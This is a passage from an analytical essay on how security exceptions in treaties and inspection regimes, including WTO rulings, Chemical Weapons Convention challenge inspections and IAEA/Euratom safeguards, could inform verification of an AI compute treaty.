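None of those rulings was based on a security exception in a treaty. Where one exists, much depends on whether it is a self-judging clause, one whose wording lets the state invoking it decide whether it applies. Such clauses usually contain a phrase such as "it considers". When Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984, the United States cited a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. It withdrew from the case in January 1985, but the court still considered the exception in its 1986 judgment. The exception did not refer to what a party considered necessary, so the court judged necessity itself and found that the exception did not justify the American actions.

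Under Article XXI(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world treaty on trade in goods, a member does not have to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

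Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has almost the same rule on information, but its rule on action is narrower. A member state may take the measures it considers necessary only in connection with arms, munitions and war material, and those measures must not distort competition in products that have no specifically military purpose. A government would struggle to fit an ordinary AI chip within that wording. It could more easily refuse to reveal what the chip was computing, because the rule on information mentions neither arms nor competition.

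The EU also has a court that can review such claims, the Court of Justice, which must rule in closed session if another state or the European Commission alleges improper use. In December 2009 it decided a group of cases about customs duties on imported military equipment. It held that governments could not avoid the duties merely by citing security, and had to show that an exemption was necessary. It also rejected the argument that customs paperwork would expose secrets, because the officials handling it had a duty of confidentiality.

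A court may be able to review a state's refusal to cooperate even under a fully self-judging clause. Djibouti took France to the International Court of Justice after a French judge refused to hand over an investigation file that contained intelligence documents. Their treaty allowed a refusal if the requested state "considers" that cooperation would harm its security. In 2008 the court held that France still had to use this discretion in good faith, and accepted that France had done so. But it also found that France had broken a separate duty to give its reasons. An inspection treaty could impose such a duty without requiring anyone to second-guess the security judgment.

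Trade panels have since ruled on Article XXI's security exception. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia had blocked its road and rail traffic to Kazakhstan and other countries. According to the panel report (WTO, 2019), Russia cited an emergency that had begun in 2014, argued that the panel had no jurisdiction to go further, and scarcely addressed Ukraine's evidence. The panel held that the exception was "not totally 'self-judging'" (quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019). A panel must decide objectively whether one of the listed situations exists. The state then has wide discretion over its security interests, provided it acts in good faith and its measures have a plausible connection to those interests.

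Russia still won the case, and *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note, calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach at all. The panel could establish the emergency from public facts, such as UN resolutions and the sanctions that followed the events in Ukraine, without asking either side for secrets. A state can therefore undergo outside review without losing or having to disclose much, at least when the danger is already visible.

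### Norway's case against the United States

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, and defended them on national-security grounds. Norway, a NATO ally, complained that June. The European Union, Canada and Mexico also complained but withdrew after reaching agreements with the United States. Norway continued with its complaint, as did China, Switzerland and Türkiye, another NATO member.

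The United States argued that joining the WTO had not limited a state's sovereign right to protect itself as it thought best. The US trade representative's filing, *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), states that WTO members "have not agreed to subject the exercise of this right to legal review". The United States accepted that a panel could hear the case, but argued that the panel could only note that a member had invoked the exception.

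Norway (2019) replied in its opening statement that the whole defence rested on three words, "which it considers". It accepted that the exception gave governments some latitude, but argued that a conditional right would mean nothing if nobody could check whether the conditions were met. It also pointed out that in 1947 American negotiators had privately worried that a member could escape its obligations by "a mere unilateral invocation" of security.

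The United States also argued that a panel might be unable to judge a security measure properly because paragraph (a) allows a member to withhold the relevant information. Norway called this speculation. Washington had published two reports, running to hundreds of pages, to justify the tariffs, and its Department of Defense had stated publicly that the military did not need them. Norway seems to have had the stronger argument, but only because tariffs are public. A government that closes part of a data centre to inspectors, by contrast, may want to hide the facts that would justify the closure.

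The same three panellists ruled against the United States in all four cases in December 2022, according to Raja (2022), *Trade: US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*. The United States had pointed mainly to a world glut of steel, and in the report on China's complaint (WTO, 2022) the panel did not find that the tariffs came "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2022) raises the question of how the panel would have treated a different emergency. Tension with China over AI might look more like an emergency in international relations than surplus steel does, so the rulings would not necessarily count against a government that closed a compute facility to inspectors.

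The United States rejected the rulings. Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), said the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to threats, according to Third World Network. Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, wrote in her notice of appeal in the Norwegian case that national security is a political matter "not susceptible to review". The appeal could not be heard because the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which had no judges left. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a note from the law firm Wiley, concluded that appealing put the disputes on hold indefinitely. *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*, the USTR's page on the case, lists it as pending.

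Pagán offered Norway mediation or a "non-violation complaint", in which a state seeks compensation for lost benefits without claiming that anyone broke the rules. This would let a government keep its security decision and still pay for the harm to others. Money could make up for lost steel exports but not for a concealed training run, so an inspection treaty would need another kind of compensation, such as extra access elsewhere.

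Paragraph (a), on information, is the closest trade equivalent of a clause that lets a state refuse inspectors, and it remains largely untested. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, no panel has explicitly defined how withheld information affects its review. The reasoning in the Russian case would not transfer easily, because the panel there could check the listed situations and paragraph (a) has no list. A reviewer may be able to examine only whether the state acted in good faith, and on the American view a reviewer could not examine even that.

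### When the secret belongs to an ally

A data centre may hold classified information that the host state received from another government. Under the rule of originator control, the host cannot pass that information on without the supplying government's consent. NATO members accepted a version of this rule in a 1997 agreement, which forbids them to release covered information outside the alliance without the originator's consent. Intelligence services rely on similar terms when they share material bilaterally.

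The principle caused an open dispute between Britain and the United States over Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. British judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about his treatment, which they thought would do little harm. The foreign secretary argued that publishing them without American consent would damage intelligence sharing. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication, largely because an American judge had already made similar findings public. The White House said it was deeply disappointed. Parliament then protected allies' control over their information with a 2013 law that stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence material in this type of case.

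Suppose an American agency uses 2,000 of the 10,000 chips in a British data centre for classified work. Britain has joined a compute treaty, the United States has not, and inspectors ask for the logs. Britain may have promised the Americans that it would not release them. The compute treaty cannot cancel that promise, because a treaty doesn't bind a state that never joined it. If the promise is itself a treaty, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't resolve the conflict, because Britain would be relying on another international obligation, not its domestic law. Britain would have to break either the compute treaty or its promise to the United States.

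In practice Britain would often side with its ally over the inspectors, because it depends on American intelligence every day, while an inspectorate might ask for access to that building once a year. Britain could avoid the conflict by obtaining American consent before it joined the treaty, or by refusing to host foreign work that inspectors may not examine. If both states joined, they could agree that the inspection duty overrides earlier promises of secrecy. Without such steps, a single state outside the treaty could keep inspectors out of part of a site in every country that hosts its classified work.

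### Two draft clauses

A clause without an exception might read: "Each party shall admit inspectors to any compute facility on its territory within 48 hours of a request." If the host closed the hall with the 2,000 chips to inspectors, it would breach the clause. Its secrecy statute would be no defence, and a court that followed the Blaškić reasoning would not add an exception. The host could plead necessity, a general defence in international law, but only if refusal were the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Routine embarrassment about a secret programme would not meet that test, though the exposure of a military operation already under way might.

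The other parties could then demand access, take the case to a court if the treaty provided one, or suspend their own obligations if the breach was serious enough, but they could not force entry. In the United States, the official who refused might still have acted lawfully, because Congress had not yet changed the statute that protected the work. American negotiators would presumably anticipate this conflict and ask for an exception, as the United States did for military sites in its nuclear safeguards agreement.

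They might add: "Nothing in this treaty requires a party to give access or information if it considers that doing so would harm its essential security interests." With that clause, the same refusal could be lawful. Under the Djibouti ruling, a court could still ask whether the host had acted in good faith. It would matter if the host had moved the classified work into the hall after hearing of the request, or had already shown the same equipment to foreign customers. The United States has rejected even limited review in trade cases and would probably do so here. Without a court or a duty to give reasons, the other parties would know little more than that 2,000 chips were off limits.

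A narrower exception could require the host to list its closed halls in advance, limit their size and let a judge or trusted expert examine each secrecy claim in private. The treaty could also count every chip in a closed hall as if it had been used for restricted training all month. The host could still keep its secret, but the 1.4 million unexplained chip-hours would count against its allowance.

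## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the American right to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, already gives inspectors a right of short-notice entry with no general exception for secret sites. Under Article IX, any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory. The United States proposed these challenge inspections and ratified the treaty, but then passed a law that lets the president refuse them.

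### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the treaty's first two years, that the draft called for challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. She writes that the proposal shocked other governments because states had until then monitored arms-control agreements only by their own means, such as satellites and spies. American and Soviet inspectors did not begin routine visits to each other's missile sites until mid-1988.

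The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that other nations were less enthusiastic than the United States about such a sweeping right. Negotiators gradually began to describe a less confrontational "inspection on request", though a state still could not have refused one. After Bush became president in 1989, his administration reviewed the question at length but did not settle how the inspections would work. In 1991, *Arms Control*, a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still listed it among the unresolved issues.

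The Gulf War spurred the talks. On 13 May 1991, Bush (1991) argued in *Statement on Chemical Weapons* that the war had shown why the world had to ban chemical weapons everywhere. He also promised that the United States would give up its right to retaliate in kind against a chemical attack once the treaty was in force. On 15 July, American negotiators presented a new text on challenge inspections, co-sponsored by Britain, Australia and Japan.

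Ten days later, a British member of parliament, Harry Cohen, asked whether Britain still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg replied, according to Hansard (1991), the parliamentary record, that "intrusive challenge inspections" were an essential part of the treaty, but he repeated none of Cohen's three conditions. Germany and France were not among the co-sponsors, but their absence is weak evidence of opposition, because Hogg said that the Western governments had consulted closely beforehand and that none of the others had since made formal representations to Britain.

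Rebarber (1994), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, wrote that the United States had dropped its original demand for unlimited access in favour of a British proposal for managed access. He credited this concession, together with Bush's promise in May, with speeding up the negotiations. Another paper from the same conservative think tank, the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, adds that the Bush administration admitted the earlier proposal was unrealistic. Both papers argue against the treaty, and stressing how much Washington had given up helped their case, but the final text supports their main point because it requires a state to let inspectors in and allows it to limit what they see. The United States most likely retreated because unlimited access would have applied to secret American sites as well.

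Britain tested managed access at its own government facilities, mainly to find ways to protect national-security and intelligence information. John Walker, a Foreign Office arms-control specialist, described the results at an expert workshop (proceedings in Tucker, ed., 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). His first lesson was that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided", as long as the host limits that access and prepares the site carefully. He also advised hosts to show everything wherever there were no secrets, since this made inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. However, hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious.

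At least seven other countries held trial inspections, including the United States, India and Sweden. The exercises used teams of about ten people, but a real inspection of a large military or industrial site could need many more. The British trials are therefore good evidence that officials can prepare a secret building for inspectors, but weaker evidence that they could prepare a whole base within a few days.

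### How a request becomes an inspection

A government that suspects a violation sends its inspection request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. The request goes to both the Director-General, who sends the inspectors, and the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the request to state the country, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can hold back the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, which gives the host less time to remove evidence.

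The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The two states in dispute may not take part. Tucker points out that because the threshold counts all members, an absent government has the same effect as one that supports the inspection. If the Council fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead.

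Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that wants to avoid inspection would have to find 31 governments willing to call the request improper, whereas in other international bodies the state that wants action usually has to assemble a majority. The Convention also discourages careless accusations. The Council reviews each case afterwards, and if it finds that the requesting state abused its right, it considers whether that state should pay some of the costs.

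### Up to five days before the door opens

The Director-General chooses the team, which may not include nationals of either the requesting state or the inspected one. The annex then sets these limits for a site that the host has not declared:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General tells the host the location | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival at the point of entry |
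| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | Within 24 hours of that arrival |
| Host brings the team to the perimeter | Within 36 hours of that arrival |
| Both sides agree on a final perimeter, or the host's version applies | Within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site |
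| Host gives access inside the requested perimeter | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry |
| Team carries out the inspection | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| Team submits a preliminary report | Within 72 hours of returning to its base |

If the Director-General gives the minimum notice, the host can therefore have 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting anyone in. At most declared sites, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours, so with the same minimum notice the total is 39 hours.

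The annex requires access "as soon as possible" and makes 108 hours the outer limit, but the US Department of Defense considers the full period an absolute right, a position Tucker calls controversial. Some delay may be innocent, since a government may need time to find out who owns the site, obtain a map and secure secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

A host that objects to the requested perimeter can propose another, but it must contain all of the original. A larger perimeter can keep inspectors farther from a sensitive building while they monitor the site from outside. It can also give them so much ground to search that they struggle to find anything. If the talks fail, the host's perimeter becomes final after 72 hours, but the host must still give inspectors access to everything inside the original one, so the dispute only delays access.

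Once at the perimeter, inspectors watch the exits and may examine departing vehicles under managed access. They may take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not search people leaving the site, or their private cars. During one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a shift change, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. That was sensible because chemicals are bulky, but an employee at a compute facility could carry out the logs, or even a copy of the model, in a bag.

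### The requesting state's observer

The government that made the accusation may send one observer, either its own national or someone from a third country, to accompany the international body's inspection team. The observer may talk to their embassy throughout and make recommendations to the team, which must keep the observer informed of its findings. The host decides how much of the site the observer sees and can refuse the observer altogether, but the final report must then record the refusal.

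In a British exercise, the organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of intelligence to collect, and the host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer called a press conference and accused the host of hiding essential information. Tucker concludes that observers should see enough to confirm that the inspection team was thorough. But the host was right about the spying, and the observer's public complaint would have sounded much the same if the host had been wrong.

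### What the host may cover up

Inside the perimeter, inspectors and host negotiate over each place. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may take the measures needed to protect national security. It may not use either ground to conceal a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives examples of what a host may do:

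- remove sensitive papers from offices
- put covers over displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronic systems
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present
- let inspectors choose only a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of areas within a sensitive building
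- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and may not collect information that is clearly irrelevant. They must also assess in their report how far the host cooperated, so the report will show if a government covered everything. The host may ask the OPCW to keep unrelated confidential data out of the report, but the OPCW decides whether to agree.

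The OPCW also protects secrets by using "blinding" software on the device that analyses samples. The software withholds part of the result, at one of five levels. The experts at Tucker's workshop accepted that this protected commercial information, but thought it seriously reduced the value of sampling.

These measures suit chemical weapons inspections because a plant's computers are usually of minor importance. The most direct evidence is in the tanks, pipes and drains, so a host can log the computers off and still prove a good deal. At a compute facility, the same steps would hide or erase much of what the inspectors came to see. Covering the racks would hide the number of chips, blanking the displays would hide the chips' power use and utilisation, and logging off would hide the jobs in progress. A full shutdown would end those jobs and erase whatever existed only in the chips' working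 memory.

Random selection would also be less effective. If 40 of a facility's 200 racks were running a forbidden job, inspectors who chose ten racks at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 40. But that helps only if the rack still holds evidence of the job when they reach it, and after five days' warning and a permitted shutdown it might not. A compute treaty that borrowed the list would probably have to forbid hosts from switching machines off or deleting logs once a request had arrived. Hosts would still have to offer other proof, but the obvious alternatives, such as power records or a rerun of the job, could themselves be secret.

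### Section 307

Treaty members have to pass laws to carry out their duties, and Congress passed the American law 18 months after ratification. Section 307 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (section 6727 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title) allows the president to refuse a request to inspect any American facility if he decides that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security.

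The president can deny an inspection after finding only that it may pose a threat, and the section does not require him to give reasons or offer anything in exchange. Because the section does not specify challenge inspections, its wording would also cover routine ones. The only apparent limit is its opening phrase, which requires the denial to be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. Private citizens have no similar right to refuse, since section 306 makes it unlawful to wilfully obstruct an inspection that the Act authorises.

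A complete denial of inspection under section 307 is hard to reconcile with the treaty. Article IX obliges each member to permit the inspection, and the treaty has no exception matching section 307. A president who used the section would therefore probably put the United States in breach, since a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse violating a treaty. A defender of section 307 could cite the host's right to take measures necessary for national security, but the annex grants that right as part of managed access, which regulates how inspectors enter and assumes that they will.

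The same Act also lets an owner refuse consent to an inspection for any reason or none. For a challenge inspection, the government must then persuade a judge to issue a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. This obstacle fits the treaty better than the previous one, because the annex expressly makes room for constitutional rules on searches. Most other countries have no such requirement, according to Tucker, and if a site has several owners who all refuse, American officials need a separate warrant for each. This could matter in a data centre where one company owns the building and others own the machines. Probable cause might also depend on foreign intelligence that the requesting state does not want to show to an American court.

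### The ban on sending samples abroad

Section 304 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 prohibits sending any sample collected in an American inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. The rule began as a condition the Senate attached when it approved the treaty in April 1997. Its supporters wanted to protect trade secrets, because a sample taken to check for illegal products can also reveal how a company makes its legal ones.

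The OPCW can still analyse samples on site, but an inspection lasts only 84 hours, and Tucker reports an OPCW estimate that a team could realistically analyse about five to seven samples in that time. If inspectors take a sample in the last two days, they may need extra time or an outside laboratory to finish analysing it. In the United States that laboratory has to be American, and a government that already suspects the United States of cheating may not trust the result.

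Senator Pete Domenici, who supported the ban, suggested a technical way around the problem. In the Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), he urges the OPCW to adopt techniques such as one from the Los Alamos laboratory, which uses sound to determine whether a sealed container holds a known chemical agent. Inspectors using such a method could confirm a violation without taking any material away.

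### The argument in the Senate

The Senate debated the implementing bill on 23 May 1997, a month after it had approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Orrin Hatch, who chaired the committee responsible, argued that the bill advanced American security interests and protected citizens' constitutional rights. Pete Domenici valued the warrant rule as a defence against frivolous challenges to companies and federal installations. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman, 2002), a briefing for Congress, states that the denial power and the sample ban are meant to protect national security and commercial information. Neither senator explained why managed access would be too weak to protect a secret site, although that is the argument section 307 most needs. The British trials suggest that managed access would usually be strong enough.

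Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, voted for the bill but objected to the denial power. He said the United States had just agreed to certain inspections and that, with few exceptions, refusing one would violate the treaty. He also thought the provision would do harm even if no president ever used it, because other countries would feel free to refuse inspections on the same grounds. He predicted that "the Chinese will seize upon the precedent we set".

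Section 307 survived partly because nobody had a convenient occasion to remove it. Biden hoped to amend the bill before it became law, perhaps when the House and Senate met to reconcile their versions, but that meeting never took place. The House first attached the text to a bill on Iranian missiles, which President Bill Clinton vetoed for unrelated reasons. In October 1998 Congress put the same text into a huge spending law.

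### Did other countries copy it?

The evidence for Biden's prediction is thin. Smithson accuses the United States of setting a dreadful example with a law full of exemptions that weaken the treaty. In April 2002 Bowman still described a danger that would arise if other nations passed similar provisions. Neither claim shows that a particular state copied section 307 or the sample ban. Any American influence is also hard to trace, because a government can refuse an inspection without a statute authorizing the refusal.

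There is better evidence that another American failure angered allies. The treaty requires members to declare industrial sites that handle certain chemicals, and by mid-1999 the United States was in violation because it had not done so. Smithson reports that Italy, France and Germany, all American allies, and China threatened in the Executive Council to stop inspections on their own territory until it did. They objected that their companies were receiving inspectors while most American companies were not. A refusal under section 307 might well provoke the same response.

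Smithson also describes how American officials frustrated routine inspections without refusing any. On one early visit, the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their hosts would neither lend them the right one nor let them buy it nearby, because it would not have been approved equipment. American officials also wanted inspectors to tag only two munitions in each storage building and, citing safety, declined to have containers of chemical agent weighed, although industry often weighs containers of the same type. They became more cooperative on some later visits. Still, a host with enough rules may be able to protect a site without using a formal power to deny access.

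### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

According to Tucker, no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, and none appears to have done so since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, which Iran denied, and Cuba accused the United States of a breach at the US base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for inspectors. Inspectors had meanwhile carried out more than 500 routine inspections in 29 countries by June 1999.

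Tucker offers several explanations. An accusing state has to supply the information behind its concern, which could expose a spy or a method of interception. It also risks retaliation, because the accused state can demand an inspection in return. If the United States had sent inspectors to an Iranian factory, Iran could have demanded an inspection of an American military base, and the president would have had to choose between managed access and section 307. A government with many secret sites therefore has more to lose from making the first request.

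An inspection might also find nothing, even if the state is violating the convention. Tucker thinks inspectors are unlikely to discover filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which the accused state could dispute. A failed first challenge inspection could damage the whole system. Some members already described such inspections as an abuse of political power. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, rejected that description in January 2002, calling them "a flexible and indispensable tool", but his government did not request one.

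Under Article IX, a member can also take the milder step of asking another to explain a suspicious activity, either directly or through the Executive Council, and expect an answer within ten days. An official who wants information without a public confrontation would probably start there. The lack of inspection requests may also mean that the threat of inspection deters cheating, as the treaty's designers intended, but it could equally mean that governments have stopped taking inspections seriously.

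Practical weaknesses may have added to the reluctance. In 2002 the OPCW had no aircraft and few skilled interpreters. In a trial in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. The OPCW also recruited no experts in forensic computing, so its teams had only general knowledge to rely on when examining a hard disk. The host could also limit their access to computer records. An inspectorate for AI compute facilities would need those skills before its first inspection.

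No country has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has used section 307 to block one. No president appears to have used it against a routine inspection either, so its effect on other governments in a real dispute is untested. If a country requested a challenge inspection of a secret American site, the president could have as little as five days after learning the location to decide whether to admit the inspectors on limited terms or refuse them and openly break the treaty.

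## Nuclear safeguards: military exclusions and Euratom's own inspectors

No government has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to a challenge inspection, but nuclear inspections are routine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna with ties to the UN, applies safeguards, which are accounts, measurements and visits intended to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Governments have argued for more than fifty years about how far national security should limit IAEA inspectors' access, and they have settled on different arrangements. Western Europe insisted on keeping its own inspectors, and the United States excluded some of its sites. The standard safeguards agreement also lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons, and Australia now wants to use that provision for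 submarines.

### What the inspectors count

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty does not impose these duties on the five nuclear powers it recognises: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

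The inspectors rely mainly on accounting. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should then hold 520. If inspectors find 517, the operator has to explain the missing three. A single shortfall of that size might be measurement error, but the same shortfall three years running would be alarming, because it would total nine kilograms and the IAEA treats eight as roughly enough for a first bomb. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits.

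This works only for material that inspectors know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the early safeguards system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

### Why Euratom's members resisted a second inspectorate

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, had inspectors before the NPT existed. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it by treaty in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. Its inspectors have a right of access at all times to the places, data and people they need. The preamble to Euratom's later agreement with the IAEA, available on the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, also mentions operating records and a system of sanctions. Euratom can put a company that breaks the rules under outside administration or take away its nuclear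 material. The IAEA has no comparable power over companies.

Euratom checks that companies use nuclear material as they have declared, not whether anyone is making weapons, so France could declare material for its bombs without breaking the rules. The Euratom treaty also keeps inspectors away from material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that the treaty doesn't cover military uses of nuclear energy at all. It ruled against the European Commission, which had sued Britain for information about the dismantling of a small naval training reactor in Greenwich.

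The United States had supported Euratom from the start, and in 1958 it accepted Euratom's inspections for the fuel that American companies supplied. By the mid-1960s it also wanted a worldwide treaty, which required Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union worried above all about a West German bomb and dismissed checks by West Germany's own partners as self-inspection. The United States therefore proposed, in a draft of early 1967, that IAEA safeguards apply to Euratom's members after three years.

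West Germany, Italy and the smaller members objected that a second inspectorate would cost money and interrupt production. It could also make Euratom's inspectors redundant, even though inspection was one of the few things Euratom did well. They also objected that France would be exempt as a nuclear power, so a common market in nuclear material would have different rules for France and its neighbours.

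Commercial secrecy mattered at least as much. West German companies were developing new reactors and ways of enriching uranium, and they feared that inspectors from rival countries or the Soviet bloc would pass on the details. They argued that the exempt nuclear powers would gain an advantage, because no foreigner would inspect American plants. *Application of Safeguards in the United States*, a paper by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, reports that Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear members objected in 1967 to inspections that the nuclear powers did not have to accept. President Lyndon Johnson responded that December by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear activities too, except those of direct national security significance.

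German engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre suggested a technical solution in which inspectors would check for missing uranium by measuring what goes into a plant and what comes out, without examining the machinery in between. The drafters of the NPT endorsed measuring the flow of material at "certain strategic points", and the standard safeguards agreement later confined most routine inspections to such points. This was a concession to industry, but it hardly hindered the inspectors, because their job was to check the flow.

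### The settlement in INFCIRC/193

The NPT lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom's members could negotiate together. In January 1968 the United States added principles that the IAEA should use existing inspections and avoid needless duplication, but had to be able to satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed the NPT but postponed ratifying it until 1975, by which time they had a safeguards agreement they could accept.

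The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement* (1973), usually known by the circular number INFCIRC/193, names seven states as parties alongside Euratom and the IAEA, including Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the European Community. The agreement took effect in February 1977, and newer EU members have since joined.

Under INFCIRC/193, Euratom keeps its own safeguards system and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings. The IAEA must make independent measurements and observations, but it must also take account of how effective Euratom's system is. Both sides could claim success, because Euratom would remain the main inspectorate and the IAEA could tell Moscow that it was not simply accepting Euratom's word.

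The protocol attached to the agreement required the IAEA, where possible, to do its routine inspections by observing Euratom's. At a power reactor, for example, a Euratom inspector might count the fuel assemblies and check the seals while an IAEA inspector watched. The IAEA could do more than watch if the two bodies had agreed to it beforehand, or if an unforeseen need was essential and urgent.

An inspector who only observes can see a colleague read a dial but can't tell whether the instrument is accurate. That may be tolerable at a reactor, where the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that anyone can count. It is much less tolerable at a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, where the result depends on sampling and calibration. For such plants, the IAEA and Euratom adopted joint teams, in which inspectors from both took part in the measurements and shared the data. Each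 body then drew its own conclusions. The IAEA seems to have done its extra work at the plants where observation was weakest.

By the early 1990s the arrangement took up a lot of inspectors' time for little extra assurance, since two people often went to a reactor to do one person's job. The IAEA's budget had barely grown for years, and after the 1991 Gulf War it needed staff for harder cases. In April 1992 the two organisations agreed on the New Partnership Approach, under which they would plan inspections together and share instruments, laboratories and training. A single inspector from either body would carry out a task for both, a principle called "one job, one person". Quality checks were supposed to ensure that each organisation could still reach an independent conclusion. The agreement allowed the IAEA to cut its inspection effort in the Community considerably.

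### Was Europe inspecting itself?

Moscow's old complaint about "self-inspection" had some force after 1992, because the one person doing the job would often come from Euratom. But the term suggests a government checking its own plants, and Euratom's inspectors worked for the Commission in Luxembourg, not for the state they were visiting. An Italian or a Belgian could inspect a German plant. Germany had occupied Belgium and the Netherlands within living memory, and both had reason to fear a German bomb, so it is hard to see why they would have helped to hide one.

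A likelier danger was that Euratom would not disclose an embarrassing discovery outside the Community. In November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate and later reached a Turkish port without it. According to most accounts, the uranium went to Israel. Euratom noticed that the shipment hadn't arrived, but it had no power to pursue the cargo outside the Community, and the public didn't learn of the loss until 1977. The case predates the agreement with the IAEA, so it offers little evidence about the joint teams, but it does show why outsiders wanted a right to the underlying evidence as well as Euratom's conclusions.

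Japan had no regional inspectorate but did not want to be treated less favourably than West Germany, so it obtained a protocol under which the IAEA would use Japan's national inspections much as it used Euratom's. The arrangement differed considerably from Euratom's because Japanese officials were checking their own country's plants, and the IAEA's independent measurements mattered more there than in Europe.

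### The American exclusion

The United States did not sign an agreement with the IAEA to carry out Johnson's promise until 1977, and it entered into force in December 1980. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008) explains that the agreement covers all civil nuclear facilities except those of "direct national security significance", and that the United States decides which are eligible. The IAEA then chooses which of those to inspect. In practice it has inspected only a few, since it has little reason to spend money checking for nuclear weapons in a country already known to have them.

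The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed the weakness of inspecting only what states declare. According to an IAEA booklet on strengthened safeguards, the agency's Board of Governors responded by approving a Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that adopt it declare much more, including some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. They also let inspectors visit places beyond the usual strategic points, normally on 24 hours' notice.

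The United States signed its version of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009. It accepted the model's text but added an exclusion. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, the exclusion protects activities with "direct national security significance" for the country, along with any "associated" locations or information. Another provision lets the United States use managed access at such places, so it can either limit a visit or prevent it.

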